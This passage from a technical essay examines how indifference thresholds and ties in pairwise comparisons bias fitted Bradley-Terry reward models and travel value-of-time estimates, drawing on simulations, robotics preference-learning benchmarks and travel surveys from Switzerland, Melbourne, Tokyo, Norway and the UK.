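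The Elo model also implies that equal players draw half their games. The 2019 paper notes that none of the competitions using these ratings has that many draws. In ten seasons of English Premier League football, about 25% of matches were draws.

Some statisticians reject the idea that the half-win estimate is the biased one. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, gives an example in which one player scores 48 points and the other 24. With no draws, the strength ratio is 2. If the same scores come from 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, Davidson's model gives a ratio of 4. Edwards finds this undesirable because many draws suggest that the players are close. He proposes estimating strengths without the influence of the draw parameter, then fitting that parameter.

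For the second record, the estimated gap depends heavily on the model. Counting each draw as half a win gives log 2, or 0.69. Davidson's model gives log 4, or 1.39, as does Bradley-Terry with the draws dropped. A Rao-Kupper model fitted to the same 72 games gives 0.93, with ν = 3.16. For a single pair, the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models each have two parameters and fit the three observed shares exactly, so choosing between them requires data from pairs with different gaps.

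### Three replies to one prompt

Liu and colleagues state Theorem 4.3 for every pair of replies that the language model might produce. Their proof assumes a reward model that matches the recorded win rate on all of these pairs at once. Usually no such model exists, because a reward model gives each reply a single score, and so the score difference between replies A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

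Suppose three replies to a prompt have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, so the gaps are 1, 1 and 2. With ν = 3 and split ties, the theorem predicts fitted gaps of 0.77, 0.77 and 1.61. The first two add up to 1.54 rather than 1.61, so no single set of scores can produce all three. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores give gaps of 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58. The theorem's error is small here, but it grows with the gaps. For true rewards of 6, 3 and 0, the theorem predicts fitted gaps of 2.54, 2.54 and 5.49, while the best fit gives 2.57, 2.57 and 5.13.

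The formula can hold on every pair only if it multiplies every gap by the same number. It does so trivially when there is no threshold, and also under Davidson's model with ν = 1, where it halves every gap. The formula is also exact if the comparisons contain no loops, as when each reply appears in only one pair, provided that the reward model can set each reply's score freely. A network that shares its weights across prompts cannot set them entirely freely. The theorem is still a good guide to the size and direction of the bias, particularly for near-tied pairs.

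The requirement that reward gaps add up can also help a developer who does not know the shape of the choice curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) studies preference data in which an unknown rising curve, the link function, turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. If the data include enough different triples of replies to the same prompt, only one set of rewards fits, up to a change of scale and a constant for each prompt. One of the paper's methods trains the language model and the curve together, allowing any curve that never falls.

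Such methods work on forced choices with a Rao-Kupper threshold and random tie-breaking, because the chance of a recorded win rises steadily with Δ. A Bradley-Terry model in which a hidden coin flip either adds log ν to Δ or subtracts it produces the same curve. A developer with only forced choices therefore cannot distinguish a threshold from this kind of noise, but does not need to in order to recover the rewards up to scale.

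### The sign in the correction algorithm

Liu and colleagues also propose an algorithm to undo the shrinkage during training. For a pair whose current gap in the network is d, the algorithm uses the formula of Theorem 4.3 to solve for the true gap that would have shrunk to d. It then computes the bias term at that true gap, subtracts the term from d, and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. Because the bias term is d minus the solved gap, the result is the solved gap itself, which is larger than d.

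This makes the bias worse. Suppose the true gap is 1 and ν = 3. Training moves the gap used in the loss towards the log-odds of the labels, which are 0.77. Because the algorithm enlarges the network's gap before computing the loss, the network's own gap settles at 0.58, which the algorithm enlarges to 0.77. The gap therefore shrinks twice, from 1 to 0.77 and then to 0.58. The minus sign is unlikely to be a misprint, since the accompanying text also describes subtracting the bias term.

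To recover the true gap, the loss needs a shrunken version of d:

d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))].

Training then settles when the shrunken d equals the shrunken true gap, which happens when d is the true gap. There is no equation to solve at each step, because the bias term now uses d directly. The resulting loss is also the exact negative log-likelihood of a forced label,

−log[½ σ(d − log ν) + ½ σ(d + log ν)].

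If we change only the sign in the published algorithm and still compute the bias term at the solved gap, we get 1.07 in this example, which is close but not exact.

Liu and colleagues describe their method as a kind of adaptive margin. That is true of the corrected version, which requires a larger lead from the winner. The printed version has a negative margin, since its loss is computed as if the winner's lead were larger than it is. If the code behind their experiments follows the printed steps, removing the shrinkage cannot explain the gains they report.

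### What carries over from transport

The value of travel time savings is the ratio of the time coefficient to the cost coefficient, so a bias that multiplied both by the same factor would leave it unchanged. If people break ties at random, ignoring a utility threshold changes both coefficients by nearly the same factor, because the threshold applies to the difference in total utility rather than to time or cost separately.

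How close it comes depends on the data. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation Despite Misspecifications*, gave conditions under which a choice model with the wrong noise distribution still gets the ratios of its coefficients right. Chang, Park and Yan (2025), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, restate them for two options in a slightly weaker form:

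- The noise may depend on the attributes only through the total value difference V.
- Among choices with the same V, the average of each attribute must be a linear function of V.

Random tie-breaking meets the first condition because the hidden coin flip does not depend on the attributes. The second condition concerns which options people face. It holds if the attribute differences follow a multivariate normal distribution or, more generally, an elliptical one. A researcher can sometimes make it hold by reweighting the observations.

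Chang and colleagues also fill a gap in the original proof, where Ruud assumed that a suitable scale factor existed but did not show that it was positive. A factor of zero would make every attribute look irrelevant, and a negative one would reverse every sign. Chang and colleagues prove that the factor is positive when the conditions hold and a few standard technical assumptions are met.

The second condition is hard to satisfy in practice. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) quotes Ruud's admission that it is "too restrictive to be generally applicable". Survey designers usually choose a few levels for each attribute, and chatbot replies differ in ways nobody designed. The question is then how far the ratios move when the condition fails.

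Suppose choices follow the Rao-Kupper threshold model, ties are split, and each pair differs on only one attribute, by a fixed amount for each attribute. The fitted gap is then between 4ν/(1 + ν)² and 1 times the true gap, and larger gaps shrink proportionally less. With ν = 3, the ratio of two such gaps can be wrong by at most a third. For example, if the true gaps are 2 and 1, the fitted ratio is 2.10 instead of 2.

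Other departures from the standard logit can distort the estimates more. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, calculates what a logit estimates when the true coefficients are −2 and 1. If the logit leaves out a large random component of people's tastes, its coefficients tend towards −1.17 and 0.67 in one of the designs, so the ratio of their sizes is 1.75 instead of 2. If it leaves out large differences in how noisy people's choices are, they tend towards −0.86 and 0.63, a ratio of 1.37. The signs are correct in both cases, and Guggisberg shows that a misspecified logit gets them right under conditions that are easy to meet.

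One of Cramer's simulations closely matches forced choices with a threshold. He generated choices from two variables and logistic noise, then left one variable out of the model. The omitted variable was +1.81 or −1.81 with equal probability, which is mathematically the same as a Rao-Kupper threshold of 1.81 with random tie-breaking. The remaining variable's coefficient fell from 1.00 to 0.61, but its average effect on the choice probability was 0.121 in both models. Leaving out the other variable moved the predicted probabilities towards one half, where the logistic curve is steepest, and this made up for the smaller coefficient.

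An attribute threshold also breaks the first condition. Two pairs of trains can have the same V, calculated from minutes and francs, even if the time difference is below the threshold in one pair and above it in the other. Travellers choose differently between the two pairs. In a linear model, the weak response to small time differences lowers the estimated value of time in general, with no matching error in the cost coefficient. Obermeyer and colleagues warn about this bias, and their simulated data show the same pattern.

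The claim that a utility threshold mainly affects scale also depends on random tie-breaking. Suppose that annotators who see no difference in quality always choose the longer reply. With ν = 3, two equally good replies tie half the time, so the longer one is recorded as the winner in 75% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model then scores it log 3, or 1.10, higher. In general, the longer reply gains log ν on every pair. The reward model therefore learns to favour length, even though annotators used it only to break ties. Tie-breaking by position is easier to handle. If the developer randomises which reply appears on the left, each reply benefits equally often, and the random-choice formula again holds on average.

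### Accuracy and length

To see how the two kinds of threshold would affect a reward model, suppose that each factual error avoided is worth 1 to annotators and each extra 100 words is worth 0.5, so 200 extra words offset one error. Half of the training pairs differ only in accuracy, and the other half only in length. The accuracy differences are split equally between one error and three, and the length differences between 100 words and 300. Annotators must pick one response from each pair, and the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model in which reward is linear in errors and words.

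In the first scenario, annotators have a utility threshold with ν = 3 and break ties at random. In the second, they have no utility threshold and notice every difference in length, but they have a hard threshold of one error for accuracy. A difference of one error therefore has no effect on their choices, and a difference of three counts as two.

| | Value of one error avoided | Value of 100 extra words | Words that offset one error |
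|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.00 | 0.50 | 200 |
| Fitted, utility threshold | 0.83 | 0.39 | 211 |
| Fitted, threshold on accuracy | 0.54 | 0.50 | 109 |

Ignoring the utility threshold shrinks both estimated values by roughly a fifth and hardly changes the trade-off between them. Ignoring the accuracy threshold leaves the estimated value of length exactly right but nearly halves that of accuracy, so 109 extra words are enough to make up for an error in the fitted model.

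The second reward model can rank two replies differently from most of the annotators whose choices it was trained on. Suppose one reply has three fewer errors and the other is 350 words longer. Annotators count the accuracy difference as 2 and the length difference as 1.75, so 56% of them choose the more accurate reply. The reward model assigns 1.63 to the accuracy difference and ranks the longer reply first. If annotators had no threshold on accuracy, 78% of them would choose the more accurate reply.

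A more flexible reward model, free to assign any score to replies with zero, one, two and three errors, would not solve this. If the three possible one-error comparisons (0 against 1, 1 against 2, and 2 against 3) are equally common, and together as common as comparisons of 0 against 3, the best fit still separates neighbouring scores by 0.54. The one-error comparisons are best fitted by no difference between neighbouring scores, but the three-error comparisons are best fitted by a total difference of 2. No set of scores can fit both, because the differences between neighbouring scores must add up to the total.

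Whether 1.00 is the right value for an avoided error depends on why annotators overlook small differences. If they do not check facts carefully enough to spot a single error, the developer probably wants the reward model to penalise it anyway. If they spot the error and consider it trivial, a reward model that penalises it would apply a standard they do not hold. Transport economists have a similar dispute about whether a saving of two minutes has value to a traveller who does not notice it, and choices alone cannot settle either question.

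### When order, scale or ratio matters

If a developer uses a reward model only to rank replies, as in rejection sampling, a utility threshold usually does no harm. The formulas above for splitting or dropping ties all increase with Δ, so a pair fitted on its own always keeps its order. Edwards treats it as a minimum requirement for a model of draws that estimated strengths follow the order of the scores when every player meets every other equally often.

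In unbalanced data, the fitted order of replies can differ from the true order. Suppose reply A beats reply C by a true gap of 3, reply B beats reply D by 1.55, and D beats C by 1.55. B is then 3.1 above C, slightly better than A. If these are the only comparisons, with ν = 3 and split ties, the fitted model puts A 2.54 above C and B only 2.44 above C. B loses more because its lead over C is the sum of two medium gaps, each of which shrinks. Reversals like this require two replies of nearly equal quality that annotators never compared directly, so they should do a developer little harm.

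The scale of the scores matters when the developer trains a language model against them with a fixed penalty weight β. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, a true gap of 0.2 gave the better reply a share of 88%. If the reward model learned from Rao-Kupper annotators with ν = 3, that share is 82% with split ties and 95% with dropped ties. The developer could get the same results from unbiased gaps by setting β to 0.133 or 0.067, respectively. A developer who tunes β by trial and error will therefore correct most of the bias without knowing about it. Kallus makes the general point that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change the best policy if the developer fixes how far the language model may drift from its original behaviour, instead of fixing β.

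No single β works if the scale varies within the data. Annotators may declare ties on half of the pairs of equally good poems but only a tenth of the pairs of equally good proofs. If they follow the Rao-Kupper model and the developer drops the ties, the reward model overstates small gaps between poems by 50% and those between proofs by 10%, so training gives poetry more weight than the annotators' preferences justify. A similar problem arises when a developer adds the reward model's score to another reward, such as one from a program that checks answers, because choosing the weights requires knowing the scale of each.

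The shrunken gap is the right one for predicting how often people would choose one reply over another when they have to pick. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.77 gives the correct win rate, while the true gap of 1 would overstate how often people choose the preferred reply. The bias in Theorem 4.3 is in the underlying reward, and the predicted win rates are accurate wherever the formula holds.

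Ratios matter whenever training can improve one quality at the expense of another, as it usually can with a language model. Tuning β cannot correct a wrong ratio, since it rescales accuracy and length together. Training on pairs with larger differences helps. In the example with the accuracy threshold, fitting only the pairs that differ by three errors raises the value of an avoided error from 0.54 to 0.67, and pairs that differ by ten errors would raise it to 0.90. But annotators nearly always agree on such pairs, so each label carries little information about the size of the gap, and the developer would need far more labels.

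## Simulations in which the true values are known

The formulas for shrunken and inflated gaps assume unlimited labels and a threshold on total value. Simulations can drop both assumptions. A researcher chooses the preferences, including a threshold, has a computer generate choices from them, and checks whether a fitted model recovers the original values. Because the researcher builds in the threshold, these studies can measure how much ignoring it distorts the estimates, but they can't show whether real people have one.

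### A five-minute threshold on travel time

Obermeyer and colleagues generated 5,000 choices between pairs of trains that differed by up to 25 minutes and up to 10 francs. They discarded pairs in which one train was both faster and cheaper, so every remaining choice was between a faster train and a cheaper one. The simulated commuters had a hard threshold of five minutes and valued time beyond it at 10 francs an hour. The researchers fitted a linear model, which ignores the threshold, and models that include one, then repeated the fits on 500 new datasets of the same size.

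| Model | Threshold, first dataset | Value of an hour, first dataset | Time coefficient, average of 500 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5.0 minutes | 10.00 francs | −0.100 |
| Linear | none | 7.62 francs | −0.077 |
| Hard threshold | 5.4 minutes | 10.67 francs | −0.100 |
| First soft form | 6.3 minutes | 11.33 francs | −0.105 |
| Second soft form | 7.5 minutes | 11.94 francs | −0.109 |

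The linear model's average coefficients imply 7.3 francs an hour, 27% below the true value. In the first dataset, the second soft form overestimated the value by almost as much, but its average coefficients imply 10.8 francs. The hard-threshold model had an advantage because the function it uses also generated the data.

Most of the linear model's error is in the time coefficient. The cost coefficient is also biased, with an average estimate of −0.632 against a true value of −0.600. In the pairs that remain, the faster train is always the more expensive one, so time and cost differences are correlated and part of the misfit affects the cost coefficient.

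Estimating a threshold makes the other estimates less precise. Across the 500 datasets, the time coefficient varied twice as much in the hard-threshold model (standard error 0.008) as in the linear one (0.004). If both standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the linear model's time coefficient would be closer to the true value, on average, in datasets of fewer than about 450 choices.

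### How many choices it takes to detect a threshold

The threshold models fitted the 5,000 choices better than the linear model by about nine units of log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed choices. Including the threshold therefore raised the probability assigned to a typical choice by about 0.2%.

Obermeyer and colleagues also varied the width of the threshold and found that the linear model's underestimate grew as the threshold widened. The table gives approximate figures for their design, calculated by replacing the logit fit with weighted least squares. For a five-minute threshold, the approximation gives 7.3 francs, the same as the 500 simulated datasets. The last column gives the number of choices needed for an 80% chance of rejecting the linear model at the 5% level.

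| True threshold | Value of an hour in the linear model (true value 10 francs) | Choices needed to detect the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9.5 francs | 40,000 |
| 2 minutes | 8.9 francs | 11,000 |
| 5 minutes | 7.3 francs | 2,600 |
| 10 minutes | 4.8 francs | 1,400 |

The thresholds that are hardest to detect also cause the least bias when ignored, though the 11% bias from a two-minute threshold could still matter to a transport ministry. In line with these figures, Obermeyer and colleagues found no significant threshold in 5,000 choices when the true width was one minute. They caution that this is not a general limit, since detection depends on how many time differences lie close to the threshold.

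A utility threshold is harder still to detect in forced choices, because most of its effect looks like a change of scale. Suppose the true gaps are 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, ν is 3, and indifferent annotators choose at random. Even a researcher who knew the gaps up to a common scale would need about 21,000 choices for the same 80% chance of detecting the departure from a logistic curve. HH-RLHF has over 160,000 pairs, but nobody knows their true gaps, and a reward model that estimates thousands of scores can fit much of the departure by adjusting those scores. An "equal" button would give the developer direct evidence of the threshold with far fewer labels.

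### A good fit with the wrong value

Obermeyer and colleagues also fitted their power function. With an exponent of 1.6, its log-likelihood was within 0.02 of that of the hard threshold model that had generated the data. But its time coefficient was −0.013, and dividing that by the cost coefficient gives 1.30 francs an hour instead of 10.

That ratio is meaningless as a value of time, because the coefficient applies to minutes raised to the power 1.6. Even when used correctly, the power function overestimates the value of long savings. It follows the true curve quite closely within the range of the data, giving a utility difference of 2.2 at 25 minutes, compared with a true 2.0. At 60 minutes it gives 9.1, compared with a true 5.5, which implies that commuters would pay about 15 francs to save an hour when they would really pay 9.17. The fitted curve keeps getting steeper, and no choice in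 the data involved a time difference long enough to reveal the error.

The same danger exists for reward models because reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards replies that score higher than any in the training comparisons. Two choice curves that fit those comparisons equally well may give different estimates of how much better those replies are.

### Undervalued hours and overvalued projects

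Cantillo, Heydecker and Ortúzar (2006), in *A discrete choice model incorporating thresholds for perception in attribute values*, gave each simulated traveller a threshold drawn from a probability distribution, then estimated that distribution from the travellers' choices. Their model allows thresholds on several attributes at once and lets those thresholds vary with a traveller's circumstances. They too found that a model without thresholds produces wrong estimates and predictions. The errors matter most when typical changes in an attribute are about as large as the threshold and the attribute contributes a lot to utility.

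They also concluded that ignoring thresholds can lead to substantial *overestimates* of the benefits of transport projects, which seems to contradict the underestimate that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The direction of the bias depends on the length of the saving and on whether small savings should count in full. In the five-minute example, the linear model values a three-minute saving at 0.37 francs, though the simulated commuters would pay nothing for it, and a 30-minute saving at 3.66 francs, though they would pay 4.17. It overstates what commuters would pay for any saving shorter than about 19 minutes and understates it for longer ones. If the government decides that every minute should count in full, the right value for the three-minute saving is 0.50 francs, and the linear model is too low for savings of any length.

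Likewise, if annotators have an indifference threshold for accuracy, a linear reward model penalises a single small error more than they do and a reply full of errors less.

### "Equal" answers in simulated surveys

Survey designers deliberately try to make the options about equally likely to be chosen, which they call utility balance. If one option is clearly better, nearly everybody picks it and the researcher learns little about the trade-off. Cantillo, Amaya and Ortúzar (2010), in *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys*, point out that utility balance pushes respondents towards indifference, where a threshold has the most effect. Their model has a utility threshold that varies between people, and estimating it requires a survey that lets respondents declare indifference. On simulated data, models without the threshold could again give wrong estimates and predictions.

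*If you choose not to decide, you still have made a choice* (Bahamonde-Birke, Navarro and Ortúzar, 2017) extended the approach to surveys with more than two options, any subset of which may seem equally good. In most cases, its model recovered the parameters used to generate the simulated answers. Two common shortcuts, dropping the indifferent answers and treating them as a decision to take none of the options, did not recover these parameters.

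According to theory, the first shortcut fails when respondents follow the Rao-Kupper model but not when they follow Davidson's, so the result depends on how the simulated respondents produce ties.

### Random rewards

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test for reward models. They generated a random reward function over prompts that were whole numbers and replies that were strings of the digits 0 to 3, then labelled pairs of replies according to the Rao-Kupper model. They trained two versions of the same neural network, one with the Rao-Kupper loss on data that included the ties and the other with the Bradley-Terry loss on data that gave each tied pair a random winner.

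Each network's error is the mean absolute difference between its reward gaps and the true ones. The Bradley-Terry network's error was larger by 0.0206 at ν = 2, 0.0237 at ν = 5 and 0.0353 at ν = 10 (ν is θ in the paper's notation).

Liu and colleagues give neither the range of the true rewards nor the total error of either network, so these differences are hard to judge. If the rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between two rewards would be a third, and the extra error would be 6 to 11% of that gap. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the extra error would be about 1% of the average gap or less. An error of 0.0353 in a gap changes the predicted share of annotators who prefer a reply by at most 0.9 percentage points.

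The differences also grew surprisingly little with ν. According to Liu and colleagues' formula, the shrinkage should be about four times as large at ν = 5 as at ν = 2, and six to seven times as large at ν = 10, but the measured differences rose by only 15% and 71%. Other errors, perhaps from limited data or incomplete training, must have offset much of the predicted bias. Some of the pattern could be chance, because there is only one number for each ν and no measure of how much it varies between random reward functions.

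The Rao-Kupper network also has better data in this comparison. For a near-tied pair, a label that can record a tie carries (1 + ν)/2 times as much information about the gap as a forced choice by the same annotator, or 1.5, 3 and 5.5 times as much at the three values of ν. Part of the network's advantage may therefore come from the labels rather than the loss. Training a Bradley-Terry network on the same labels, counting each tie as half a win for each option, would separate the two effects.

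A further test would simulate annotators who have no threshold (ν = 1) but keep a threshold in the model. A developer who corrected these annotators' forced choices for a threshold with ν = 3 would inflate small gaps by a third, so a threshold model is not a safe default if annotators have no threshold.

### Robots that accept "About Equal"

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) had applied Krishnan's threshold to reward learning five years earlier, in robotics. *Asking Easy Questions* studied robots that show a person two possible movements and learn a reward function from the person's choices. The robot decides what to ask, and a popular method is to pick the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. A household robot using this method to learn how fast to reach for a plate might ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres a second. That question splits the candidates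 in half, but few people could see the difference between the two speeds.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that the best question under this method is an absurd one, a choice between two identical movements. They proposed maximising information gain instead, which is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the person's own expected uncertainty. A question scores well if the robot cannot predict the answer but the person would find the question easy.

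One study of robots that learn from preferences let people answer "About Equal", using Krishnan's formula with a threshold of 1. It simulated four tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, with 100 random sets of reward weights, and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. With the "About Equal" option, the robots learned faster and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers. The option still helped when each person's threshold was drawn at random between 0 and 2 and the robot did not know it.

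These gains come from better information. With a threshold of 1, an answer that can be "About Equal" carries 15% more information about a gap near zero than an ordinary logit choice does, 39% more about a gap of 1, and 90% more about a gap of 2. The gains do not measure the bias from ignoring a threshold, because the robot had the right choice model in both conditions. Bıyık and colleagues used an ordinary logit for forced choices. Their measure of success also ignores the length of the weight vector, so it would not change if a bias shrank or inflated every gap by the same factor.

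A second simulation supports this explanation. Bıyık and colleagues kept the "About Equal" button but had the robot discard those answers. Learning slowed in three of the four tasks and hardly changed in the fourth, an abstract system with linear dynamics.

In their user study, fifteen people did the driving and tossing tasks and twelve worked with a real robot arm. All of them had to pick a winner every time, with no "About Equal" button. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier, and in the driving and tossing tasks they were significantly less likely to say that they could not tell the two options in those questions apart. So real people do meet pairs that they cannot distinguish, at least when an algorithm seeks out such pairs. The study does not show how they would have used the button. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for this kind of research,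 kept the option for others to try.

### Teachers that mark pairs equal

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark in which simulated teachers compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. The "Oracle" teacher prefers the clip with the higher true reward, however small the difference. The "Equal" teacher does the same for large differences but marks the clips as equal if their rewards are close. The cut-off is a tenth of the reward the robot currently gets over a clip of that length, so it rises as the robot improves. The learner is a plain Bradley-Terry model that counts an equal label as half a win for each clip.

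On the hardest walking task, with a four-legged robot, the learner did better with the Equal teacher than with the Oracle, even though the Oracle's labels were perfect. A likely reason is that the Oracle's labels give only the order of two clips. Because those labels are always consistent, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the learner widens the predicted gap between the clips, whether the true difference is large or tiny. An equal label stops this by indicating that the gap is small. The experiment supports letting annotators declare ties and shows that half-wins can work in practice, but it does not compare half-wins with a threshold model.

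Another of the teachers, "Stoc", chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, exactly as the learner assumes. Both algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested often did poorly with it. In the walking tasks, with a few thousand labels or fewer, label noise did more harm than the learner's lack of a threshold.

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which clips to show. On the four-legged robot, methods that picked the pairs the learner was least certain about received more equal labels than other methods and still produced better walking. The Equal teacher makes no mistakes, so an equal label always means that the true difference is below the cut-off. A human annotator who marks two replies as equal may have misjudged a real difference, so the label is weaker evidence. This may explain why the result seems at odds with the case for easy questions in robotics.

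## What travel-choice surveys found

Most of the evidence that real travellers have a threshold comes from stated choice surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical trips with printed times and prices.

### Swiss train commuters

Obermeyer and colleagues took their real data from the Swiss national study of the value of time. About 180 respondents each made about nine choices between two train routes for a commuting trip. The routes differed in travel time, fare, the interval between trains and the number of changes. The differences in travel time ranged from one minute to about 45, and were two minutes or less in a fifth of the choices, so a small threshold could show up in many of them.

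The researchers fitted a linear model and their three threshold functions. The p-value is the chance of an improvement at least as large over the linear model if commuters had no threshold.

| Model | Threshold | Time coefficient | Cost coefficient | Value of an hour, large savings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | −0.127 | −0.305 | 24.98 francs | |
| Hard threshold | 2.76 minutes | −0.159 | −0.274 | 34.82 francs | 0.02 |
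| First soft form | 2.17 minutes | −0.151 | −0.285 | 31.79 francs | 0.03 |
| Second soft form | 2.31 minutes | −0.152 | −0.286 | 31.89 francs | 0.03 |

All three thresholds lie between two and three minutes. Including them raises the value of large time savings by 27 to 39% and lowers the value of short ones, as this table shows in francs an hour.

| Time saved | Linear | Hard threshold | First soft form |
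|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 25.0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 5 minutes | 25.0 | 15.6 | 18.3 |
| 10 minutes | 25.0 | 25.2 | 24.9 |
| 20 minutes | 25.0 | 30.0 | 28.3 |

The evidence for a threshold is fairly weak. A plain logit treats nine choices by one person as if nine people had made them, so the true p-values are probably higher. Obermeyer and colleagues could not tell whether the threshold was hard or soft. They also tried a function that shrinks small differences but counts large ones in full, and it fitted no better. If a 20-minute saving counts as 20 minutes rather than 17, the value of large savings should rise by less than the first table suggests.

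The data do not show why commuters discounted small savings, but commuters are unlikely to have missed them, because the survey printed the travel times on the page. If they ignored a two-minute difference, they presumably did not care about it or did not think it worth the effort of considering. People who compare chatbot replies have to find the differences themselves, so they may overlook some that they would care about.

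### Twelve minutes in Melbourne, 76 seconds in Tokyo

In *Attribute thresholds and logit mode-choice models*, Young and Bertram (1985) estimated far wider thresholds for people travelling to central Melbourne. The average respondent ignored differences between two modes of transport that were smaller than 12 minutes or 12 cents. Those amounts were 22% of the travel time and 32% of the cost, which implies that a typical trip took about 55 minutes and cost about 38 cents.

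Ignoring a threshold on cost tends to raise the estimated value of time, because it makes travellers look less sensitive to money than they are. Ignoring thresholds on both time and cost can make the estimate too high or too low.

In *Minimum Perceivable Difference in Urban Railway Route Choice* (2004), Kato, Onoda and Ieda extended Krishnan's utility threshold to choices among several railway routes in Tokyo. They estimated a threshold worth about 76 seconds of riding time. Their demand forecasts for a real railway project differed by only 1 to 2% with and without the threshold, and they concluded that planners had little practical need for it.

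In theory, the effect should be small in a case like this. If a minute on a Tokyo train matters as much relative to the noise as a minute in the Swiss linear model, 76 seconds is worth 0.16 in utility. Two equally good options would then tie about 8% of the time. If ties were broken at random, ignoring the threshold would shrink small gaps by less than 1%.

The estimates from the three places are hard to compare. The Tokyo threshold applies to total utility, while the other two apply to single attributes. The Melbourne travellers were also choosing between modes of transport, which differ in comfort, parking and other things a model may leave out. People who stay with their usual mode for such reasons can seem to ignore small differences in time.

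Cantillo and co-authors applied their models to real surveys as well as simulated data. *A discrete choice model incorporating thresholds for perception in attribute values* used an ordinary stated preference survey, and *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys* used one with an option to declare indifference. In both papers, the survey data led to the same conclusions as the simulated data. The second study is the closest of these studies to chatbot comparisons with an "equal" button, because respondents reported their indifference directly rather than leaving researchers to infer it from the shape of the choice curve.

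### Overstated benefits and understated values

The simulations showed that a model without a threshold can overstate a project's total benefit while understating the hourly value of large time savings. The Swiss data allow an estimate of both errors.

If a railway project saves three minutes on nine trips out of ten and 20 minutes on the tenth, the Swiss estimates give three different benefits per trip.

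| Model used for estimation | How the appraisal counts savings | Average benefit per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every minute at the same rate | 1.96 francs |
| Hard threshold | Small savings discounted, as in the survey choices | 1.13 francs |
| Hard threshold | Every minute at the rate for large savings | 2.73 francs |

The linear figure is 74% too high if small time savings should count for as little as commuters' choices imply, and 28% too low if every minute should count in full. The Swiss threshold curves cross the linear one at about ten minutes, so for these commuters the overestimate arises in projects where most savings are shorter than that.

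### Prospect theory

Many surveys have found that people will pay less per minute for small time savings than for large ones. An indifference threshold is only one possible reason. Another comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and each further unit matters less than the one before. If this effect is stronger for money than for time, the value of a minute rises with the size of the saving, even if nobody ignores small differences.

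Hjorth and Fosgerau (2012) tested this in *Using prospect theory to investigate the low marginal value of travel time*, using an internet survey of about 6,400 Norwegians. Each respondent described a recent trip and then made nine choices between a faster, more expensive version and a slower, cheaper one. In eight of the choices, one option kept the usual travel time. An earlier Danish survey had only choices of that kind, which determine only the ratio between the curvatures of the money and time curves. In the ninth choice, both travel times differed from the usual one, which let the researchers estimate each curvature separately.

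For short car trips, the weight people gave a cost grew as its size to the power 0.875, and the weight they gave a time difference grew as its size to the power 1.015. Someone who would pay at most 10 kroner to save five minutes would pay at most about 22 kroner, not 20, to save ten. The money curve bent significantly in four of the five groups of trips, while the time curve was close to straight in most of them. Hjorth and Fosgerau concluded that prospect theory remained a possible explanation, but they did not compare it with a threshold model.

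Short trips by public transport, the group most like the Swiss commutes, were the exception. For these trips, the money curve was nearly straight and the time exponent was 1.13, so small time differences counted for less per minute than large ones. A threshold on time would produce that pattern, but one such result among five groups could be due to chance.

The Norwegian estimates imply that, on long car trips, the value of a minute rises by about 27% when the saving doubles from 20 minutes to 40. A hard threshold of 2.76 minutes, the size found in the Swiss data, would raise it by only 8%, so it is too small to explain the whole increase.

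### Varied tastes

The UK's 1994 national survey offered time changes of three to 20 minutes. Mackie, Wadman and colleagues (2003), in *Values of Travel Time Savings UK*, recommended a model that discounts changes shorter than 11 minutes. A change of t minutes below that threshold counts as 11 × (t/11)^m minutes, and longer changes count in full. If m is 1, there is no discount. The estimate of m for commuters was 2.09, so a five-minute saving counted as about two minutes, a discount of 58%.

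Tjiong (2015), in *Re-estimating UK appraisal values for non-work travel time savings*, fitted the same formula to 4,737 choices by 695 commuters but let sensitivity to time and to cost vary from person to person. This model, a mixed logit, averages the logit formula over a distribution of tastes. The log-likelihood rose from −2,691 to −2,432, a far larger improvement than any threshold produced in the Swiss data. The estimate of m fell to 1.09, which is not significantly different from 1, and the discount on five minutes fell from 58% to 7%.

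Tjiong's estimates of the value of time ranged from 5.6 to 9.3 pence a minute depending on the number of random draws in the simulation, and Tjiong chose a run near the middle, at 7.13 pence. The result for small savings was more stable. Across every run and every assumed distribution of tastes, m never exceeded 1.23, the value at which a five-minute saving is discounted by 17%.

Differences in taste can look like a small threshold. When time and cost differences are both tiny, noise dominates, and the share choosing the faster trip depends on people's average sensitivity to each. A minority who care intensely about money raise the average sensitivity to cost, which makes time seem less valuable. When the differences are large, each person chooses firmly, and those people affect the share no more than anyone else does. With the distributions that Tjiong estimated, very small time savings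 would seem to be worth about 13% less per minute than very large ones, even if no traveller had a threshold. That leaves most of the original 58% discount unexplained, and Tjiong calls for further research into why the discount shrank so much.

The Swiss model lets the value of time vary with income and trip length but otherwise assumes everyone has the same tastes. Its threshold might also shrink in a mixed logit, which lets tastes vary between people. A threshold fitted to labels pooled from many annotators could shrink in the same way.

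### What the survey format may add

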